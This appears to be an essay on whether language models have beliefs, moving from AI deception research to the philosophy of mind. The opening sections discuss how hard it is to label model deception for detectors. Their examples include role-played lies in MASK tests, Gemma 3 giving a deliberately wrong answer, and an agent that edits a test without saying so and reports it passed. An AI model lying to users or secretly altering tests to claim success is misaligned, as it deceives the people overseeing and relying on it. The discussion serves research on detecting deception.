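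Models also play roles. In one example from MASK, a set of tests for dishonesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who is guarding classified documents and has an embarrassing incident to hide. The US president then asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but its answer read like a short story, with descriptions of the agent's posture and racing pulse. MASK would count this as dishonest, but Gemini may have been writing a character's lie, as a novelist does, without deceiving anyone.

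Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in ordinary use. The larger and newer models mostly answered no for MASK prompts but were much more likely to answer yes for prompts from real users. When asked what job the author of a MASK prompt probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often guessed AI researcher. Smith and colleagues accept that asking may itself have made the model suspect the story was invented, so these answers don't prove that it had recognized this when it first replied.

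Another test tried to exploit models' reluctance to help with weapons. A user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help him make a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. The model Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter, which would seem to be a deliberate lie, but then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. That explanation would have undermined any attempt to fool him. The model may have been looking for a way to refuse while still following the instruction to give a letter.

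A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini it was Qwen, a model made by a different company, and then asked it about itself. If Gemini still believed it was Gemini, its claim to be Qwen was a lie. But it was very hard to get it to drop the claim, whereas models playing characters from MASK nearly always gave their real identity when told they could stop role-playing. Perhaps Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen. It has no body or memories to consult, so a prompt may be fairly good evidence of who it is.

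Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these problems. Researchers could label an example as deceptive if the model's written reasoning includes a plan to mislead. This works when the model writes its plan down, but a detector tested only on such examples might be detecting the written plan, and could miss a model that deceived without writing one. Researchers could instead train a false belief into the model and get it to lie about that, but they would still need to check that it held the belief. They could also look only for statements that the model believes to be false. They would then not need to show that the model intended to deceive, but they would still need to establish what it believed.

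Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about models that act as agents, for example by writing and running code. If a model tells its user that a test passed and then edits the test without saying so, the edit is evidence against what it said. In a conversation, a model's statement can be compared only with other statements.

Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's view of belief, so they also face the problem that different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same behaviour. This problem is worse for language models than for animals, because we know roughly what an animal wants, such as food or safety. Using the causal-game definition, we could narrow down the explanations by guaranteeing the outcome a model seems to want and checking whether it still misleads anyone. But we usually have to describe that change to a language model in a prompt, and the model may treat the description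 as a new story to act out.

Even with perfectly labelled examples, a detector that uses a model's internal activity might not work. Block's lookup machine could contain thousands of misleading answers that have nothing in common internally. No real model works like that, but Smith and colleagues think a less extreme version is possible. For example, no single part of the chess program in Dennett's story made it get its queen out early. If a language model deceived people in a similar way, a probe trained on some of its deceptions might not recognise the others.

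## Whether a complete mechanistic account would leave something out

Suppose researchers overcame these difficulties and found a definition that applied correctly to every machine, animal and person. We could then work out which states of a brain or a network were beliefs and what each was about. Some philosophers think we still wouldn't know why those states were beliefs. Philosophers first raised this worry about pain, which seems harder than belief to explain in physical terms.

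### Pain and heat

Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, compares two statements:

- Heat is the motion of molecules.
- Pain is the firing of C-fibres.

C-fibres are a kind of nerve fibre, and philosophers use them as a stand-in for whatever physical state goes with pain. Saul Kripke argued that if statements like "heat is the motion of molecules" and "pain is the firing of C-fibres" are true, they couldn't have been false. Yet we seem able to imagine heat without moving molecules, and pain without C-fibres. Kripke thought that in the case of heat, we are really imagining something else that feels warm and makes the mercury rise in a thermometer. We can't say the same about pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke therefore doubted that pain is a physical state.

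Levine thought this went too far, because what we can imagine is a poor guide to what is possible. He drew a weaker conclusion, that there is an "explanatory gap" between physical accounts of pain and how pain feels. Before anyone knew about molecules, people thought of heat as whatever expands mercury, makes some gases rise and so on. Physics and chemistry explain how moving molecules do all this, so there is nothing left to explain. C-fibres might similarly explain why you pull your hand away from a needle, but nothing we know about them explains why their firing should hurt.

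Replacing C-fibres with a functional state doesn't close the gap, since we can still ask why a state with that role should hurt. We could reply that it just does, much as physicists accept the value of the gravitational constant without deriving it. Levine accepted unexplained facts in basic physics, but found it odd that they should turn up again only in something as highly organised as a brain.

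The gap also affects what we can find out. Aliens might behave as we do when injured, but have hydraulic nervous systems in which valves open where our C-fibres would fire. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, the aliens don't feel it, but they do if pain is either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of valves. Everything we have observed fits both accounts. If we knew why the firing of C-fibres hurts, we could look for the same feature in the valves. Levine concluded that even if some statement of this kind is true, we cannot tell which.

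### Why belief seemed easier

*Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 1995) gives a reason to expect that a complete mechanistic account of most of psychology would leave nothing out. It separates the "easy" problems, which concern what a system can do, from the "hard" problem of why doing it comes with any experience. We can explain an ability by finding a mechanism that has it. For example, biologists explained the gene by showing how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on. Someone who accepts that account and then asks what makes DNA a gene hasn't understood the word "gene". But a person can accept a full account of how the brain tells red from green and still ask, without misunderstanding any word, why seeing red feels like anything.

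Bernard Baars's theory holds that the conscious contents of the mind are those in a "global workspace", where many specialised processes can use them. The theory might well explain how people can report what they see and act on it, but Chalmers objects that it doesn't explain why information in the workspace should be felt.

Belief isn't on Chalmers's list of easy problems, but learning, memory and language count as easy, and belief seems to belong with them. Suppose a robot learns that its charger is in the kitchen. It goes there when its battery is low, tells visitors where the charger is, and searches the other rooms if somebody has moved it. If you knew exactly how it did all this and still wondered whether it believed the charger was in the kitchen, it is hard to see what you would be wondering about except whether it was conscious.

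Many philosophers therefore divided the mind in two, with sensations on one side and beliefs and desires on the other. Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet argue that thought has no explanatory gap, and they take this as evidence that thinking has no feeling of its own. Alvin Goldman disagrees, because he thinks someone who had never doubted anything would learn something new on first feeling doubt. But Goldman is talking about conscious episodes, and he accepts that the beliefs we keep while thinking about other things are just dispositions.

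Belief is somewhat less well defined than the comparison with genes suggests. Biologists agreed on what genes do, but philosophers still disagree about what role a state must play to be a belief and what gives it its particular content. This disagreement shows only that the definition is unfinished. It doesn't show an explanatory gap, which would be something left unexplained even by a finished definition.

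There are four arguments that belief has a similar problem after all. Such an argument might show that machines don't have beliefs, that nobody can define belief in physical terms, or just that a correct definition wouldn't explain why anything has beliefs. One of these conclusions can be true while another is false. For example, if belief turned out to be a chemical process that occurs only in neurons, computers would have no beliefs, but belief could still be defined in physical terms.

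### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a badly burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against the claim that such a program literally understands the story.

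Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but he has a large batch of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. Unknown to him, the symbols he receives are background information, a story and questions about it, and the symbols he returns are answers. He gets so good at this that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing more than he has, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the story either.

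The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that a system inside Searle can't understand anything that he doesn't. But a laptop with a nearly empty disk can simulate a computer whose disk is full. Searle would have no idea what the man in the restaurant did if we asked him in English, but would produce the right answer if we asked in Chinese. We would expect roughly this if the memorised program had beliefs about the story and Searle didn't.

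Searle says that the part of him that speaks English and the part that handles Chinese are nothing alike. The English part knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. He also thinks the systems reply would attribute understanding to too many things, since under some description his stomach runs programs as well. A functionalist can answer the point about the stomach, because nothing in a stomach has the causes and effects of a belief about a restaurant. The point about hamburgers is stronger, because Schank's program dealt only in text and nothing connected its symbol for a hamburger to hamburgers.

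Supporters of the robot reply would add that connection by putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms. They say its symbols would then be about the things the robot sees and handles. Searle replies that he could take the computer's place inside the robot. Some of the symbols he received would come from the camera and some of those he sent would move the arms, but he wouldn't know that, and he would understand no more than before.

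Searle also points out that anyone who gives the robot reply has admitted that a program isn't enough by itself. That seems right, but it doesn't undermine definitions that already take a system's surroundings and history as inputs. And unless we have already rejected the systems reply, we can't conclude that the robot doesn't understand the symbols just because Searle doesn't know where they come from.

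Another reply to Searle is that the program could copy every firing of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines a man doing this with water pipes, opening and closing valves as the rules direct. He says the pipes copy the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce understanding. Whether that matters depends on whether simulating understanding is enough to produce it. Functionalists think belief is more like addition, which a simulated calculator really performs, than like a storm, which makes nobody wet when it is simulated. The example of the room doesn't show that they are wrong.

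The argument applies to language models as well. A model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce each word or part of a word. Someone doing one every second on paper, without stopping, would take more than 6,000 years to produce a single word, and wouldn't need to understand any of the conversation. Searle meant his argument to cover any program, so it doesn't matter that training set the parameters and nobody wrote the rules.

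A defender of the model can say that nobody expected the person doing the sums to understand, just as nobody expects a processor chip to. If teleosemantics is right, the model's states get their content from what training selected them to do, and doing the arithmetic by hand wouldn't change that. The two sides are then repeating the dispute over the systems reply, and it is hard to see how the Chinese room could settle it without assuming the answer.

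Searle accepts that machines can have beliefs. He says that people are machines, and that an artefact with the right causal powers could think. He also allows that belief has a physical definition. He compares belief with photosynthesis, which depends on chemistry and might or might not be possible with something other than chlorophyll. He rejects any definition that mentions only a program. But he doesn't say which causal powers matter, so we can't use his view to tell whether an unfamiliar machine has beliefs.

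Searle thought we could rule out beliefs in simple machines without any test. He quotes McCarthy's remark that thermostats can have beliefs, and says that any theory with this consequence is false, because the study of mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. Lewis and Bennett could agree with him, since neither of their accounts attributes beliefs to anything as simple as the coin checker.

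### Content that comes from consciousness

Searle later argued that unconscious states have content only because they can give rise to conscious ones. This is one version of the phenomenal intentionality theory, which holds that all content comes from conscious experience, directly or indirectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) sets out several arguments for it.

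One reason to think a complete mechanistic account would leave something out is that experience seems to have content without anyone having to interpret it. If you have the experience of seeing a red cube, it thereby seems to you that there is a red cube. It is much less obvious why a state that merely has certain causes and effects should be about anything.

Suppose a computer stimulates a brain in a vat exactly as the world stimulates the brain of someone lying on a beach. It seems natural to say that the brain in the vat also believes it is on a beach, although it has never had any contact with one. If so, the belief can't get its content from contact with beaches.

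Supporters also claim to solve the disjunction problem and related problems. Whenever there is a rabbit in front of you, there are also attached rabbit parts. The same things cause thoughts about either, so it is hard to find a physical fact that makes your thought be about the rabbit rather than its parts. Supporters reply that thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about rabbit parts.

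This last argument assumes that having a thought feels a certain way, apart from the words and pictures that go with it. The sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to see you. Terence Horgan and John Tienson think you will notice a difference in what it is like to think each meaning, even though the words in your head are the same.

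Critics say that the difference comes from mental images or emotions. One critic, Robert Wilson, reports thinking that George Bush was president while recalling television footage of a speech, then having the same thought after a break without any similar experience. Perhaps different feelings can carry the same content, as some supporters allow. But people who introspect carefully disagree about what they find, so their reports are a weak basis for a theory of content.

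The theory has more trouble with beliefs we aren't thinking about. You presumably believed five minutes ago that grass is green, and you probably weren't having any experience of thinking so. *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023), a post on a philosophy blog, calls the theory a nonstarter as a general account for this kind of reason, since so much of the mind is unconscious. Supporters have several ways to respond, and these have different consequences for a machine that has no experiences:

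| Account of unconscious beliefs | Supporters | A machine with no experiences |
|---|---|---|
| They have no content | Angela Mendelovici, David Pitt | Has no contentful beliefs |
| They are dispositions to have conscious thoughts | Searle | Has no beliefs |
| They get content from their functional links to conscious states | Brian Loar, Horgan and Tienson | Has no beliefs |
| They have the content that an ideal conscious interpreter would give them | Uriah Kriegel | Might have beliefs |

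The first response is hard to believe, because a commuter's memory of the route home seems to be about the route even when he is thinking about dinner. Searle's response keeps the memory's content but makes it depend on a conscious thought that the commuter may never have. Yet a state in his brain is already guiding him along the route, and if that state's role explains his driving, we have some reason to think that the role gives it content too. Kriegel's response more readily allows that a machine's states have content, but on his view we would decide what an unconscious state means much as an interpretationist does.

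Preston Lennon defends the related view that conscious experience determines what a thought is about. He answers the objection that this view is chauvinistic because it denies thoughts to creatures that have them. One version of this objection is that psychologists have found evidence of unconscious thought.

The phenomenal theory implies that if there is an explanatory gap for experience, there is also one for belief. It doesn't by itself imply that machines lack beliefs, because some machines may be conscious. Nor does it rule out a physical definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that consciousness might itself consist in functional role or in links to the environment, in which case a functional or causal theory of content would also be true.

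On most versions of the phenomenal theory, the number that Smolin and Wilder used to predict a model's decisions is a degree of belief only if the model has experiences. If Levine is right, we couldn't find out whether it has them from its behaviour or its activations.

Someone who holds the phenomenal theory can accept that belief may be hard to detect. But developers would still need a word for the states that guide what a model says and does, and they could still test those states, alter them and check whether they were accurate. The theory would change what developers could rightly call the states, and perhaps how they ought to treat the model, but not what they could predict.

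### What Mary doesn't know about "plus"

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about how people see colours. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson argued that if she already knew all the physical facts, what she learns must be a further fact.

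Philip Goff applied the argument to meaning in 2012. His version goes roughly like this:

1. A man hears someone say "plus" and understands it. Mary knows every physical fact about what is going on in his head at the time.
2. She can't work out from those facts whether he experiences the word as meaning plus or as meaning quus, the function that matches addition only for small numbers.
3. If she could share his experience, she would know that it was plus.
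4. Experience is inside the head, so if this were a physical fact, it would be one of those she already had.
5. So it isn't a physical fact.

If this argument works, it shows that nobody can define in physical terms what someone means, a much stronger conclusion than Levine's. It doesn't show that machines have no beliefs. A machine might mean addition by "plus" if the extra, non-physical fact were also true of it, though we would have no idea how to check.

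Each of the later steps is open to challenge. Someone who thinks there is no special experience of meaning will reject the third. The fourth is doubtful because Goff gives Mary only the facts about the man's head. Earlier, Oscar's thoughts about water seemed to depend on what was in the rivers, and the worn gear counted as faulty only because of what the machine had been for. If meaning plus also depends partly on the man's schooling, or on what his brain evolved to do, Mary is missing some of the relevant facts.

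We could repair the argument by giving Mary every physical fact in the universe, past and present. She would then have every fact that a teleosemanticist or an interpretationist could need. Kripke would presumably say that she still couldn't tell whether the man means plus or quus. But she may not be missing anything, because if the two functions differ only for numbers too large for him ever to consider, there may be no fact about which he means. Dennett would accept that, but Goff thinks we know from our own experience that we mean plus. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how confident we are that we can know this by introspection.

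### Davidson on laws and rationality

Davidson didn't appeal to experience at all. In 1970 he argued from three claims that seem to conflict:

- Mental events cause physical ones. For example, noticing that it is raining makes someone pick up an umbrella.
- Whenever one event causes another, they fall under a strict law, meaning a law with no exceptions.
- No strict laws connect mental events with physical ones.

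Davidson reconciled them by saying that each mental event is also a physical event. The strict law covers the two events under their physical descriptions, not as cases of noticing or believing. He called this view anomalous monism. It is monism because there is only one kind of event, and "anomalous" because strict laws don't govern the mental.

The third claim rests on his view that we have to interpret people as reasonably rational. Suppose scientists announced a law that anyone whose brain is in state B believes it will rain. We then meet a woman whose brain is in state B, but she hangs out her washing, leaves her umbrella at home and bets on sunshine. We would say that she doesn't believe it will rain and that the law has an exception. If the scientists insisted on their law, they would no longer be using "believes" for what explains her behaviour. Nothing in physics requires people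 to be rational, so physics can't rule out such cases.

AI researchers treat probes much as Davidson would expect. Slocum and colleagues' probe classified falsehoods as true in prompted models, but those models often dropped the falsehoods when challenged. Nobody concluded that the probe result settled what the models believed. A probe provides useful evidence about belief, but that evidence doesn't override all the evidence from the model's behavior.

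Davidson concludes that nobody can define belief in purely physical terms. His argument applies equally to people and machines, so he isn't denying that a machine could have beliefs.

A definition may not need the strict laws Davidson had in mind. Biologists can say what a heart is without having exceptionless laws about hearts. Davidson also accepted that two people who are alike in every physical respect can't differ in what they believe. If so, each complete physical description goes with one set of beliefs, and an endless list of such pairs would have no exceptions. The list would be useless, and Davidson could fairly deny that it was a law. But its existence would mean that the physical facts determine what everyone believes, even if nobody can summarise how.

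A better summary would have to include rationality, as McCarthy tried to do with his criteria. The philosopher John McDowell, who was sympathetic to Davidson, doubted that anyone could write down everything that rationality requires. He may be right, but a definition that allowed for borderline cases could work with an incomplete list, and Smolin and Wilder's formula already covers a small part of those requirements.

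### Physicalist replies

Physicalists, who think that the physical facts fix all the others, have answered the gap in several ways, and some of their answers work better for belief than for pain. In *Real Acquaintance and Physicalism*, Goff describes an older generation of physicalists who denied that there was a gap. On their view, "pain" just means whatever state plays the role of pain, so we can tell from the word's meaning alone that anything with such a state is in pain. They also held that Mary would learn no new fact on seeing red, and that we can't even conceive of a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person that has no experiences.

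Few people find that convincing about pain, but it is much more attractive as an account of belief, as the robot with the charger suggests. If "belief" names a role, then showing how a state fills that role explains belief as completely as physicists have explained heat. The physicalist still has to describe the role, including the part that determines whether a belief is about quarters or discs.

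Other physicalists say that we discover what mental states are the way chemists discovered that water is H₂O, which nobody could have worked out from the meaning of "water". They add that an identity needs evidence but no explanation. Once you know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, it makes no sense to ask why the two were always in the same place. *Function and Phenomenology* makes this kind of objection to Chalmers, arguing that when he asks why experience accompanies certain functions, he assumes that the experience is separate from them.

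Levine's aliens are still a problem for this reply, because we need some way to tell which identity is true. Belief raises a similar puzzle. A belief might be any state with the right role, or it might also need the right history, and Swampman would behave the same way in either case. For belief, it seems reasonable to simply choose the definition that is more useful in biology and psychology, but that would be a strange way to settle whether an alien was in pain.

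A third group accept that Mary learns something. Goff says in *Grounding, Essence, and the Knowledge Argument* that few philosophers now dispute this, and that the real disagreement is over whether it shows anything about what facts there are. On this view, Mary gets a new concept of a physical fact she already knew. Philosophers call this a phenomenal concept because people normally acquire it by having the experience. Mary is like a man with amnesia who reads a biography of a war hero and later finds out that he is the hero. He already knew about the hero's life, and now he has a new way of thinking about it.

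The appeal to phenomenal concepts might explain why we feel that there is a gap even if experience is entirely physical. But it relies on a physical account of concepts. If the phenomenal intentionality theory is true, and concepts get their content from experience, then this reply relies on experience, which still needs a physical explanation. Physicalists who appeal to phenomenal concepts therefore have good reason to want a theory of content that doesn't rely on consciousness.

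Levine saw only one way for a materialist to escape his argument, which was to deny or dissolve the intuition behind it. He thought this would require a more drastic view of experience than most materialists wanted. According to Closer To Truth, a television series and website about science and philosophy, he has since moved towards the view that experience is something new that physics can't explain.

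Illusionists say that experience only seems to have a quality that no physical account could explain, and that the task is to explain why it seems to. Dennett held a view of this kind. Illusionists can accept that people are in pain and deny only that pain has this quality. They can give this reply to the many people who find the view absurd because it is hard to see how you could be wrong about whether something hurts.

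An illusion is a kind of mistake, so illusionists need an account of how a brain can represent something that isn't so. They can't say that brain states get their content from phenomenal experience, because they don't think it exists. Their answer to the problem of consciousness therefore depends on a mechanistic explanation of false belief.
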